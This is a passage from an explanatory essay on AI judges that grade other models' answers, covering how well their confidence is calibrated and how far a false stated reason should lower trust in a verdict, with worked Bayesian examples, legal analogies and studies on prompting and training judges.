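The judges in that study are now old. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, November 2026) tested newer ones on several sets of paired answers, including JudgeBench.

| Judge | Right on JudgeBench | Calibration error over several tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% | 8.7 points |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93.1% | 3.8 points |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 84.4% | 7.5 points |
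| Jev 1.14 | 82.3% | 1.9 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.1% | 5.6 points |

These errors are much smaller than most of those Tian and colleagues found, although some come from easier tests. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate of the five judges and the worst calibrated. It may have been underconfident, because it was wrong only about 7 percent of the time on the two sets of pairs for which the paper gives its accuracy, and overconfidence alone can't produce a calibration error larger than the share of wrong verdicts. Jev was the best calibrated and gives no reasons, so a judge's confidence can be reliable even if it doesn't explain its verdicts.

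Li, Miao and colleagues also tested whether a judge's confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. GPT-6 Astra's stated confidence did so with an AUROC of 0.907 on JudgeBench and 0.894 on RewardBench, an easier set of paired answers. When the model was at least 90 percent confident, it was wrong 2.0 percent of the time on JudgeBench and 3.5 percent on RewardBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence separated right from wrong verdicts less well. It made 68 percent of its JudgeBench errors at 90 percent confidence or more, compared with 25 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

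Sorting verdicts by confidence can save money. The researchers accepted Jev's verdict when its confidence, averaged over both orders of the answers, was at least 90 percent, a threshold they had fixed in advance. Otherwise they asked GPT-6 Astra. On 1,610 new pairs, they sent 31.5 percent to GPT-6 Astra, including 85 percent of the pairs Jev had got wrong. The combination was right 93.4 percent of the time and cost 41 percent as much as GPT-6 Astra alone, which was right 92.5 percent of the time.

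But confidence that works on one kind of material can fail on another. The same paper tested three judges on 200 general chatbot responses, asking whether each contained made-up claims, without supplying any source to check against. GPT-5.4 was right 56 percent of the time, with an average confidence of 96 percent. Jev did no better, and its AUROC was 0.498, so its confidence was useless for telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

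Mislabeled responses may account for some of this gap. The responses came from HaluEval, a collection of texts labeled for whether they contain made-up claims. In another part of HaluEval, people rechecked 26 short answers where the labels contradicted both Jev and GPT-6 Astra, and agreed with the judges on 24. Correcting the labels cut GPT-6 Astra's calibration error across the 240 answers in that check from 12.3 points to 1.0. Nobody rechecked the labels on the longer responses, so the true gap there is unknown.

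A judge's confidence is also a less reliable sign of a right verdict when the writing style is misleading. Among pairs where Jev was at least 90 percent confident, it was wrong on 7.9 percent when the worse answer was the more elaborately written one, and on 1.5 percent when the better answer was. Style can therefore push a judge toward the wrong verdict while its confidence stays high.

When small models judge their own work, their confidence barely separates right from wrong. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) covers 17,420 self-evaluations by 13 models, most with seven or eight billion parameters. Average confidence was only half a percentage point higher when the models were right than when they were wrong. In 21 of the 52 combinations of model and dataset, they were more confident when wrong.

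### Reading confidence from the judge's activations

A probe estimates how likely a verdict is to be right from the judge's activations, the numbers it computes internally, rather than from what the judge writes about its confidence. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) recorded the activations at the last token of each judge's output. Their probe is a weighted sum of these activations, with the weights chosen to give the lowest Brier score on thousands of verdicts with known outcomes. It needs only one run of the judge, so it takes about a tenth as much computation as asking the judge ten times.

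The table gives the calibration errors for two of the judges. The probes were trained on tasks similar to the familiar correctness tasks, but not on JudgeBench or RewardBench.

| Judge and test | Stated confidence | Agreement over ten runs | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, familiar correctness tasks | 13.1 points | 20.2 points | 2.5 points |
| Llama 70B, JudgeBench | 14.5 points | 22.4 points | 7.7 points |
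| Llama 70B, RewardBench | 4.5 points | 4.1 points | 6.7 points |
| Qwen 32B, familiar correctness tasks | 10.8 points | 13.7 points | 2.8 points |
| Qwen 32B, JudgeBench | 10.7 points | 19.8 points | 5.9 points |
| Qwen 32B, RewardBench | 2.7 points | 3.5 points | 10.6 points |

The probes were much better calibrated on JudgeBench but worse on RewardBench, where their confidence estimates were too low. Radharapu and colleagues explain that judges are usually right on RewardBench, so the high confidence they habitually state happens to match their accuracy.

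The probes were hardly better than the judges' stated confidence at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. On JudgeBench, the probe for Llama 70B had an AUROC of 0.581, compared with 0.580 for stated confidence. For Qwen 32B, the figures were 0.712 and 0.692. The probes roughly halved both judges' calibration errors on JudgeBench, so they would give a developer a more accurate estimate of how many verdicts are wrong, but they would do little to identify which ones.

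### Whether a correction carries over to another task

A developer who knows that a judge is overconfident can correct its figures. One common method, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of every confidence figure by a number T:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = ln(p / (1 − p)) / T

where p is the original confidence and q is the corrected one. In the worked example, T = 2.12 turns 95 percent into 80 percent, and it would turn 99 percent into about 90. Another method, Platt scaling, multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds a second, which can also shift all the figures up or down.

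Neither correction normally changes how the verdicts rank by confidence, so the AUROC stays the same and the judge's confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones no better than before.

A correction can also make a judge's stated confidence less accurate on a new task. If the judge in the example is used on an easier task and is right 95 percent of the time, its original figure is accurate and the corrected one is 15 points too low.

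Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested how often this happens. Thirteen judges stated the probability that an answer was correct in eight areas, including mathematics, programming and summarization. The researchers fitted a correction in one area and applied it in another, for 1,176 combinations of judge, areas and answer-writing model. In the main set of 448, the results were:

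| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Cases made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling, fitted on another area | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling, fitted on 16 answers from the new area | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on another area | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on 16 answers from the new area | −0.171 | 9% |

Platt scaling often failed to carry over to a new area. Temperature scaling carried over fairly well, probably because it fits only one number, and 16 labeled answers from the new area improved it slightly. The choice of method therefore mattered at least as much as where the labeled answers came from.

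Platt scaling fitted on answers from another area had less potential to help stronger judges and more potential to hurt them. For four newer judges with seven to nine billion parameters, it made the Brier score worse in 55 percent of cases. It also made Claude Sonnet 4.5's score worse by 0.052 on average, while fitting the scaling on 16 answers from the new area improved the score by the same amount.

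A developer could not reliably predict trouble from the difference in the judge's accuracy between the two areas. The correlation was only 0.25, with a 95 percent interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and it fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers.

The study has only 40 questions per area, and small models wrote all the answers. Small samples worked less well for Li, Miao and colleagues, who fitted a separate temperature for Jev on each of three tasks, using a few dozen pairs for two of them. On new material from the same tasks, the correction helped on HaluEval but made the probabilities worse on JudgeBench and RewardBench. Sixteen labeled answers may be enough to correct a badly overconfident small judge, but a judge already close to calibrated needs more.

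### Does confidence fall when the reasons are wrong?

Readers would want a judge's confidence to be lower than usual when its verdict is right but its reason is false. To test this, researchers could compare a judge's average confidence in right verdicts with sound reasons to its average in right verdicts with unsound ones. No published study appears to have done this. Subramanian and Li, Miao and colleagues didn't ask their judges for reasons. Tian and colleagues tested stated confidence, but their reply format put the confidence figure before the explanation, so the figure couldn't depend on what the explanation said.

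There is some reason to expect a drop, because some right verdicts with wrong reasons are lucky guesses. Take the earlier example of a judge that finds the flaw in 80 of 100 pairs and guesses right on 10 of the other 20. If it states 100 percent when it has found the flaw and 50 percent when it is guessing, its AUROC will be

(80 × 1 + 10 × 0.5) / 90 ≈ 0.94

GPT-6 Astra's 0.907 on JudgeBench isn't far below that. A judge whose confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones this well is probably less confident when it guesses, even when the guess is right.

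That argument fails if the judge follows a misleading cue or believes its own false reason. Token probability is especially likely to miss the problem. A judge that has just written that step 4 of the seven-step proof divides by zero will almost certainly write "reject", whether or not the complaint is true, so the token probability shows how well the verdict fits the reasons. When Qi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write an analysis and a verdict in a fixed format, the token probability was above 99.9 percent for at least 99.4 percent of verdicts, which is too little variation to show when the reasons are wrong.

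Qi and colleagues looked for warning signs in the written analysis instead. Their judges checked claims one at a time against a document, and the researchers measured what share of a judge's intermediate conclusions agreed with its verdict. In a test of claims about job seekers, this share averaged 0.925 for right verdicts and 0.685 for wrong ones. So reasons that conflict with the verdict are a sign that it may be wrong, even when the token probability is close to 100 percent.

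On FEVER, a set of factual claims paired with Wikipedia passages, 59 percent of the judge's errors came with analyses that mostly or entirely agreed with the verdict. Agreement alone was barely better than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.529, where chance is 0.5. Counting negative words such as "not" and "never" worked much better. Some correct verdicts also score low on agreement. If a judge correctly approves the first six steps of the invented proof and rejects the proof because of step 7, only one of its seven conclusions agrees with its verdict.

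Judges can be less confident in flawed reasoning than in correct reasoning when someone else wrote it. Zhou, Chang and Wu (2025), in *ConfProBench*, asked models how likely each step of a solution to a science problem was to be correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave flawed steps a probability 48 points lower than correct ones on average, but for the small Qwen2.5-VL 3B the gap was only 3 points. A judge writes its own reasons, however, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user, largely regardless of whether it is correct.

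Stated confidence can also stay high when a judge's reasons change almost completely. In *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026), researchers challenged judges after their verdicts. Judges that reversed a verdict usually wrote a new justification that had little in common with the old one (average overlap 0.23). Opposite verdicts can't both be right, but confidence fell by only about 5 points on average, and every confidence score in the study was between 70 and 100.

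Agreement over repeated runs has a different weakness, because it compares only the verdicts and ignores the reasons. If a judge rejects a proof ten times and blames a different step each time, the agreement is 100 percent, though at most a few of the complaints are likely to describe the real flaw.

Li, Liu and colleagues planted one error in each wrong answer and collected 700 right verdicts, but 68 of the explanations failed to name the error. A missing experiment, which would take little extra work, is to ask the same judges for a confidence figure after each explanation and see whether those 68 stand out. The researchers would need to compare questions of similar difficulty, since hard questions could lower confidence and produce more wrong reasons even if the judge never noticed that a reason was wrong.

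## How far a wrong reason should lower trust in the verdict

A judge can remain confident when its reasons are wrong, so a reader who finds a false reason has to decide how much to trust the verdict. The reader could ignore the reasons and trust the verdict as far as the judge's track record warrants. A stricter reader would treat the work as unjudged. The reader could also lower trust by an amount that depends on how often this judge gives false reasons for right verdicts and for wrong ones.

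### The case for ignoring the reasons

The English judge Lord Mansfield (1705–1793) supposedly advised a new colonial governor to decide cases promptly and never give reasons, because "your decisions may be right, but your reasons are sure to be wrong." The quotation site WIST (2021) takes the story from an 1867 book. The advice assumes that people can judge better than they can explain. This was true of fingerprint examiners when they excluded suspects. Their exclusions were usually right, but other examiners could rarely confirm the specific differences they marked.

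A reader who ignores an AI judge's reasons has to rely on its record on work of known quality. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge by its sensitivity, the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity, the share of incorrect answers it rejects. Suppose these are 90 and 80 percent. Out of 100 good answers and 100 bad ones, the judge rejects 10 good and 80 bad, so 80 of its 90 rejections, or 89 percent, are right. That figure already includes rejections with bad reasons, so a reader who lowers trust whenever a reason fails, but never raises it when a reason holds up, will trust the judge too little on average.

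A faulty reason is sometimes no cause to trust the verdict less. In the security reviews that Hu and colleagues audited, each of the five kinds of fault was between 1.00 and 1.08 times as common in the reasoning for right verdicts as in the reasoning for wrong ones.

All six models in the study wrongly reported a flaw in 103 safe functions, and the audit found a reasoning fault in 98 percent of these cases. But a fault is a strong warning sign only if faults are clearly rarer behind right verdicts, which can't be judged from wrong verdicts alone. The models' verdicts were also not very accurate, so they would deserve little trust even if their reasons were ignored.

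Appeal courts sometimes ignore reasons too. Under Florida's "tipsy coachman" rule, described in The Florida Bar's *Tales of the Tipsy Coachman*, an appeal court upholds a trial court's right result, despite wrong reasons, if anything in the record supports it. The appeal court can read the record and find a better reason itself, so it isn't relying on how often the trial court has been right before. Similarly, someone who understands calculus can reread the seven-step proof, find the gap in step 7, and keep the rejection while discarding the complaint about step 4. A reader who can't follow the proof can't check the verdict this way.

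### The case for voiding the verdict

American courts are stricter with government agencies. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court held that courts must judge an agency's order on the grounds the agency relied on. Friendly (1969) explains in *Chenery Revisited* that a court that finds a wrong reason sends the case back for reconsideration, even if it might have upheld the same order for a different reason.

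The Chenery rule is partly about who has the authority to decide. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (2007) argues that the rule makes accountable officials adopt the grounds for a decision, so that the agency's lawyers can't supply them afterward. Some uses of AI judges may call for the same strictness because the people affected are owed a valid reason, but that doesn't determine whether the verdict is probably right.

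Voiding a verdict means judging the work again, and the second verdict may well match the first. This happened in the *Chenery* case. After the 1943 ruling, the Securities and Exchange Commission reconsidered the matter, gave new reasons and reached the same result, which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld in 1947.

Another argument for voiding the verdict concerns evidence. In the essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*, a listener named Arthur hears surprising claims about rocks from a famous geologist and from a delinquent teenager. Arthur believes the geologist and doubts the teenager, which is reasonable as long as neither gives an argument. Two other people then make surprising claims about physics, one with a detailed explanation and the other with several leaps of faith. Once Arthur can assess the arguments, the speakers' reputations should matter much less. By the same logic, a judge's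 good track record shouldn't restore trust in a verdict whose argument the reader has examined and found false.

Judging a verdict by its stated reasons alone works only if those reasons include everything the verdict rested on. A geologist may recognize a rock from long experience but explain the identification poorly, and AI judges often leave out things that influenced them. In such cases, the judge's track record can provide further evidence about whether the verdict is right.

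### Discounting by a measured amount

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how to combine the track record with the failed reason. It is simplest in terms of odds. The odds that a piece of work is bad are the probability that it is bad divided by the probability that it is good, so a probability of 75 percent gives odds of 3. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability. The rule is:

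odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the work is bad than if it is good. Here the evidence is that the judge rejected the work and gave unsound reasons. On bad work, the probability of this is

P(reject | bad) × P(unsound | reject, bad)

where the vertical bar means "given". The same product for good work goes underneath, which gives

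odds(bad | reject, unsound) = [P(bad) / P(good)] × [P(reject | bad) / P(reject | good)] × [P(unsound | reject, bad) / P(unsound | reject, good)]

The three brackets stand for the base rate of bad work, the judge's track record and the failed reason.

If unsound reasons are as common in right rejections as in wrong ones, the reason bracket equals 1 and the reader should ignore the unsound reason. Hu and colleagues' models came close to this. The reader should disregard the verdict when the reason bracket exactly cancels the track record. Suppose a judge is four times as likely to reject bad work as good work, but only a quarter as likely to give unsound reasons when a rejection is right as when it is wrong. The two brackets multiply to 1, which leaves the reader with the base rate of bad work.

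Trust can fall further. If the reason bracket is smaller still, a rejection with unsound reasons makes the work look better than it did before anyone judged it. If the judge never gives unsound reasons when it correctly rejects work, the bracket is zero, and any work it rejects for unsound reasons must be good.

Most studies supply only half of the reason bracket. Li and colleagues, who planted one error in each wrong answer, checked explanations only when the verdict was right. On their hard questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash's explanations failed to name the error in 55.6 percent of these cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's failed in 16.7 percent. A judge that preferred the flawed answer had presumably not recognized the error, so we can assume that its reasons always failed. Suppose that each judge is right 80 percent of the time, which means odds of 4. After a failed reason, the odds that the verdict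 is right become

Gemini 2.5 Flash: 4 × 0.556 ≈ 2.2, or 69 percent

Gemini 2.5 Pro: 4 × 0.167 ≈ 0.67, or 40 percent

A bad explanation lowers trust more when it comes from the judge with the better explanations, because it is a stronger sign that something went wrong. These figures are based on few explanations, so they are more useful for illustrating the method than for describing the two judges.

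The type of fault also matters. In the study by Mikhailov and colleagues, people found that judges' reasons fitted their verdicts about as often when the verdicts were wrong as when they were right, so a mismatch would be only weak evidence that one of those judges' verdicts was wrong. Qi and colleagues found a much larger difference between right and wrong verdicts when their judges checked claims about job seekers. A developer therefore has to measure this difference for each judge, task and kind of fault.

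### What a failed reason costs the proof judges

The VerifierBench scores from Kong and colleagues allow a fuller calculation, which the researchers didn't make themselves. At its highest setting, GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3 percent of the invalid proofs. It accepted 78.9 percent of the valid ones, so it wrongly rejected 21.1 percent. If half of all proofs are invalid, the probability that a rejected proof really is invalid is

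0.733 / (0.733 + 0.211) ≈ 78 percent

Next we need the share of those rejections with unsound reasons. The scores show only that between 0 and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's correct rejections had seriously wrong reasons. The midpoint is about a quarter, or 18.2 percent of all invalid proofs. Suppose also that every rejection of a valid proof has unsound reasons, since a valid proof has no error that could justify rejecting it. Then a rejected proof whose reasons are unsound is invalid with probability

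0.182 / (0.182 + 0.211) ≈ 46 percent

The probability was 50 percent before the judge said anything, and a rejection with a failed reason barely changes it. The judge's track record multiplies the odds by 3.47 and the failed reason multiplies them by about 0.25, for a combined factor of 0.86. That is close to 1, the value at which voiding the verdict would be exactly right.

The table gives the same calculation for six judges. The last column shows how much the result could change if the share of seriously wrong reasons were at either end of its possible range.

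| Judge | Chance the proof is invalid after any rejection | After a rejection with unsound reasons | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 78% | 46% | 0–63% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76% | 40% | 0–57% |
| GLM-5.2 | 79% | 47% | 0–64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 62% | 0–77% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89% | 58% | 0–74% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91% | 45% | 0–62% |

Even at the top of the range, a wrong reason lowers trust by at least 12 percentage points for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejections still deserve some trust at the midpoint because it rejected only 6 percent of the valid proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected even fewer, but trust in its rejections falls by about half. When Claude correctly rejected a proof, its reasons usually matched the experts', so a wrong reason from Claude is stronger evidence of a false rejection.

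These results depend on what counts as unsound. The calculation uses the rejections that scored only 0.5, and some of those had reasons that were incomplete rather than false. If every list of errors with any fault counted as unsound, even one that included the fatal error but omitted a smaller one, the figure for GPT-5.5 would be between 63 and 78 percent. Trivial faults in a judge's reasons should therefore lower trust in its verdict only slightly.

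Treating every false rejection as having unsound reasons may also be too harsh. Nearly all of GPT-5.5's false rejections were overly strict, and a reader who checks a complaint about a missing justification might find that it is indeed missing. If half of the false rejections passed the reader's check, the chance that the proof is invalid would be 63 percent when the reasons failed the check and 84 percent when they passed. Under the original assumption, a rejection whose reasons passed would be certain to be right.

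The test's grading instructions also count a proof as incorrect even if all its errors are recoverable, so some of the "right" rejections may be of proofs that a mathematician could repair with a small correction.

Finally, half of the proofs in a real application may not be invalid. For GPT-5.5, the results at other base rates are:

| Share of proofs that are invalid | After any rejection | After a rejection with unsound reasons |
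|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46% | 18% |
| 50% | 78% | 46% |
| 80% | 93% | 78% |

When a judge's reason turns out to be false, the reader can trust the verdict only about as much as the base rate supports. If most of the work is bad, a rejection with a false reason is still probably right, but the reader could have reached the same conclusion without the judge.

### When the check on the reasons can be wrong

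So far the reader has known for certain that the reasons were unsound. In practice, a person or another model has to check them and will make mistakes. Suppose that a checker flags 80 percent of unsound reasons and 10 percent of sound ones. For GPT-5.5, the shares of proofs that the judge rejects and the checker flags are

invalid proofs: 0.8 × 0.182 + 0.1 × 0.551 ≈ 0.201

valid proofs: 0.8 × 0.211 ≈ 0.169

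With equal numbers of valid and invalid proofs, a flagged rejection is right with probability

0.201 / (0.201 + 0.169) ≈ 54 percent

instead of 46 percent. If the checker raises no flag, the same calculation gives 93 percent, compared with 78 percent before the check. The check is useful in both directions, and a developer who uses it only to find bad verdicts wastes half of its value. A checker that flags sound and unsound reasons equally often would leave the figure at 78 percent either way.

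A second judge can also restore some trust. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) combines several judges' votes by multiplying their likelihood ratios, which it does by adding the logarithms. A rejection from Gemini 3.1 Pro has a ratio of 0.490/0.060, or about 8.2. If GPT-5.5 rejected a proof for an unsound reason and Gemini then rejected it too, the odds that the verdict is right would be 0.86 × 8.2 ≈ 7, a probability of about 88 percent. Multiplying is correct only if, among proofs of the same quality, one judge's mistakes don't make the other's more likely. If both judges tend to reject proofs with unusual notation, the true probability would be lower.

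The judge that rejected the seven-step proof over step 4 reported 95 percent confidence. If rejections at that confidence are right 95 percent of the time, the starting odds are 19 to 1, and multiplying them by GPT-5.5's 0.25 leaves about an 82 percent chance that the rejection is right. If they are right only 80 percent of the time, the chance drops to about 50 percent. Both figures assume that a wrong reason should lower the odds by the same factor for confident verdicts as for others, which nobody seems to have measured.

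### When only some of the reasons are wrong

Judges often list several reasons, and a reader may find that only one is false. This matters less if the judge rejected the work, because one real fatal flaw among the other reasons is enough to justify a rejection. Accepting a proof is justified only if every step it depends on is correct.

Suppose that a judge alleges three fatal flaws, and each has a 40 percent chance of being real. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one is real is

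1 − 0.6³ ≈ 0.78

Now suppose that a judge accepts a proof after ten checks, each 97 percent likely to be right. The chance that all ten are right is

0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74

A rejection based on three doubtful complaints can therefore be better justified than an acceptance based on ten nearly certain checks. This assumes that the judge checked everything that mattered. If it missed something, the acceptance is even less justified.

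Judges also seem to wrongly accept and wrongly reject answers in different ways. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines judges that decide after reading arguments from a model that proposes an answer and a model that criticizes it. False acceptances mostly came from too little work, as when a judge repeated one side's claim as if it had verified it. In false rejections, the judge typically worked through the problem but reached the wrong conclusion. A reader can test a rejection by checking the flaw it alleges, but for an acceptance it is more useful to look for steps the judge never examined.

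Kong and colleagues allow for this difference in their own proof judge, which accepts a proof only if all eight runs accept it. On 94 proofs kept out of its training, this rule raised the share of invalid proofs it rejected from 77.0 to 85.0 percent and lowered the share of valid proofs it accepted from 81.4 to 79.4 percent. If half the proofs were valid, acceptances would be right 84 percent of the time instead of 78. Rejections would still be right about 80 percent of the time, because the rule increases right and wrong rejections in nearly the same proportion.

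Courts have also dealt with partly wrong reasons. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the Food and Drug Administration's refusal to approve flavored e-cigarette liquids. The agency had refused mainly because the applicants lacked strong enough scientific evidence. It had earlier called the applicants' marketing plans critical, but then didn't evaluate them. The agency argued that this made no difference, because it had refused other applicants after reading very similar plans.

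The justices noted that a court may not need to send a decision back when many findings support it and only one is unsound. Likewise, a rejection can still be justified when one complaint is wrong, if another is real and serious enough. But the justices left the FDA's argument for a lower court to decide. According to The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025), showing that an agency would have reached the same result doesn't always excuse the error.

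### Why one false reason casts doubt on the others

It's tempting to cross out the false reason and leave the others as they were. For the judge that alleged three flaws, that would leave two, with a chance of

1 − 0.6² = 0.64

that at least one is real. But all three complaints came from the same reading of the proof. If one turns out to be invented, the judge is more likely to have been careless throughout.

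A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that the judge reads half of its proofs carefully, and each flaw it alleges then has a 70 percent chance of being real. It reads the other half carelessly, and each alleged flaw then has a 10 percent chance. The average is still 40 percent. Once the reader refutes one complaint, the chance that this was a careful reading falls from 50 percent to

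(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25

The chance that at least one of the other two flaws is real is then

0.25 × (1 − 0.3²) + 0.75 × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.37

Before the refutation, the model gave a 62 percent chance that at least one of the three complaints was real. That is lower than the 78 percent for independent complaints, because complaints from a careless reading tend to be wrong together. Refuting one complaint lowers the chance by 25 points here, compared with 14 if they were independent.

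A wrong reason can lower trust in an acceptance even more. Suppose that 90 percent of a judge's acceptances come from careful readings, in which each check is right 99 percent of the time, and the other 10 percent come from careless readings, in which each check is right 79 percent of the time. The average is again 97 percent. If one of ten checks proves wrong, the chance that the reading was careful falls to 30 percent, and the chance that the other nine checks are all right is only about 36 percent. So even if someone repairs the step that the judge got wrong, the rest of the proof needs to be checked again.

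Confirming a complaint raises trust in the verdict. Once the reader establishes that one alleged flaw is real and fatal, the rejection is justified even if the other complaints are wrong. When time is limited, it therefore makes sense to start with the complaint most likely to be both real and fatal.

Even if every complaint is false, the work may still be bad because of a flaw the judge didn't list, like the gap in step 7 of the seven-step proof.

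### When the reasons did not decide the verdict

The argument so far might seem to depend on the judge's stated reasons having led to its verdict, and often they didn't. If a judge rejected the seven-step proof because of a label, refuting its complaint about step 4 doesn't refute the basis of its decision.

The measured discount still works when a judge's stated reason isn't what led to its verdict. The formula uses only how often unsound reasons accompany right and wrong rejections, and researchers can count both without knowing how the judge decided. But a reader who finds the stated reason false can't simply conclude that nothing supports the verdict.

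A false reason can lower trust even if the judge wrote it afterward. A judge that has already decided to reject a proof will look for a flaw to cite, and it can find a real one only if the proof has one. Suppose that a judge rejects proofs purely because of labels that have nothing to do with their quality. Its rejections alone are then worthless. Suppose also that it manages to cite a real fatal flaw in 60 percent of the bad proofs it rejects, and invents a flaw in all other cases. Starting from even odds, an invented flaw leaves odds of

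0.4 / 1 = 0.4

or a 29 percent chance that the proof is bad. The judge wanted to find a fault and didn't find a real one, which is some evidence that there was none.

When the same judge cites a real fatal flaw, the proof is certainly bad, even though the flaw did not influence the decision. A reason that readers can check against the work is evidence regardless of who gave it or why. Anyone who checks the gap in step 7 can see that the proof is incomplete, whether the complaint came from a careful judge, a judge reacting to a label or a student guessing.

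How much a false reason should lower trust in a verdict depends on how closely the judge's reasons follow the work it is judging. If a judge writes "the argument lacks rigor" about everything it rejects, it gives that reason for good and bad proofs alike, so refuting the reason should not change trust in the verdict. When a judge works through a hard calculation and bases its verdict on the result, a false step in that calculation should lower trust in the verdict much more.

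## Getting judges to give sound reasons

Developers can try to make a judge's reasons reflect the work it is judging more closely by changing its instructions, which takes almost no effort. They can also train it on its reasons as well as its verdicts.

### Asking for reasons

Many developers ask a judge for reasons, hoping it will check the work more carefully. Whether this improves the verdict seems to depend on when the judge writes the reasons and what it is told to look for.

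Jayarao and colleagues tested three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, with and without lengthy reasoning before the verdict. With reasoning, the largest model, which has four billion parameters, improved from 77.1 to 96.1 percent accuracy on pairs that tested reasoning, and from 60.1 to 78.8 percent on difficult chatbot answers. It gained only one point on easy chatbot answers. Reasoning took roughly twice as much computation. Showing the judge seven solved examples took about eight times as much and helped less than half as much.

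Safety questions were an exception. A written checklist gave 95.3 percent accuracy, compared with 87.7 percent for reasoning, probably because the right verdict depends on a policy that a judge can't work out by thinking. Even with reasoning, the smallest model stayed below 50 percent on the safety questions and the difficult chatbot answers.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested judges that were told to skip the explanation they normally wrote before the verdict. On easier cases, most judges' verdicts became less consistent. On hard cases, weaker judges often got much worse, but a few of the strongest stayed about the same or improved slightly.

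Jin and Chen got a very different result with code. They gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one, and used three sets of instructions. The first asked only whether the program met the requirement, and the second also asked for an explanation. The third asked for a verdict, an explanation of any rejection and a corrected program. The table shows how often the models rejected correct programs in the largest of the three collections of tasks.

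| Judge | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |

GPT-4o also stopped accepting buggy programs, but it had accepted only 3.7 percent of them to begin with. Half the programs were correct, so a judge that rejected everything would be 50 percent accurate. GPT-4o's overall accuracy fell toward that level, from about 80 percent to 63 percent with an explanation and 56 percent with a fix, because it rejected more of the correct programs.

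The two studies don't really conflict. Jin and Chen's instructions put the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation couldn't improve it. Only the instructions could have changed the verdicts, and a model told to describe and repair a fault seems more likely to report one. Jayarao and colleagues' judges reasoned first, and their instructions didn't ask for repairs. The studies also used different models and tasks, but together they suggest it's better to have the judge reason before its verdict and not to ask for a fix in the same request.

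Asking for an explanation doesn't ensure a sound one. When Jin and Chen's models were given the longest instructions and correctly rejected a buggy program, they described its symptoms correctly at least 91 percent of the time but named the official bug type only 38 to 75 percent of the time, depending on the model and the collection.

An advantage of a proposed fix is that a computer can test it. Jin and Chen ran the original program and the judge's corrected version on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If both versions passed and behaved identically, or if only the original passed, they overturned the judge's rejection. In the largest collection, this cut false rejections from an average of 69.0 to 28.9 percent, while false acceptances rose only slightly. However, the benchmark's tests are nearly an answer key, and a developer with tests that good could run them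 on the original program and would hardly need the judge.

### What training on verdicts rewards

Training can change a judge more deeply than instructions can, but developers usually train judges on verdicts alone. In a common method called group relative policy optimization, the judge assesses the same work several times. The algorithm then makes assessments with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

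Suppose a judge assesses the seven-step proof four times. The table shows each reward and, in brackets, its distance from the average of the four.

| Assessment | Reward for the verdict alone | Reward only if verdict and reason are both right |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects because of the gap in step 7 | 1 (+0.25) | 1 (+0.75) |
| Rejects because of the division in step 4 | 1 (+0.25) | 0 (−0.25) |
| Rejects because the argument "lacks rigor" | 1 (+0.25) | 0 (−0.25) |
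| Accepts | 0 (−0.75) | 0 (−0.25) |

When only the verdict counts, training strengthens the false complaint about step 4 exactly as much as the true one about step 7.

Right verdicts with bad reasons are more common when a judge has only two possible verdicts, because it can guess. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that right answers with invalid reasoning were very rare on a set of mathematics problems. But when models compared pairs of chatbot answers, typically 20 to 30 percent of their right verdicts came with critiques that missed a human critic's main points.

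To reward sound reasons, a developer needs a way to check them automatically. The same researchers asked models to check 49 critiques that people had labeled as correct or incorrect. GPT-5 mini was right 49 percent of the time on its own and 86 percent of the time when it compared the critique's main points with a human's. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 73 and 92 percent. The sample is small, but the gap suggests that a checker needs either a human's reasons to compare against or special training.

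### Penalizing invented flaws in DeepSeekMath-V2

Shao and colleagues chose special training. They built their judge of proofs in five steps:

1. They collected 17,503 competition problems and had a DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs 0, 0.5 or 1.
2. They trained a judge to list a proof's problems and then score it. The reward depended on the format of the assessment and on how close its score was to the mathematicians'.
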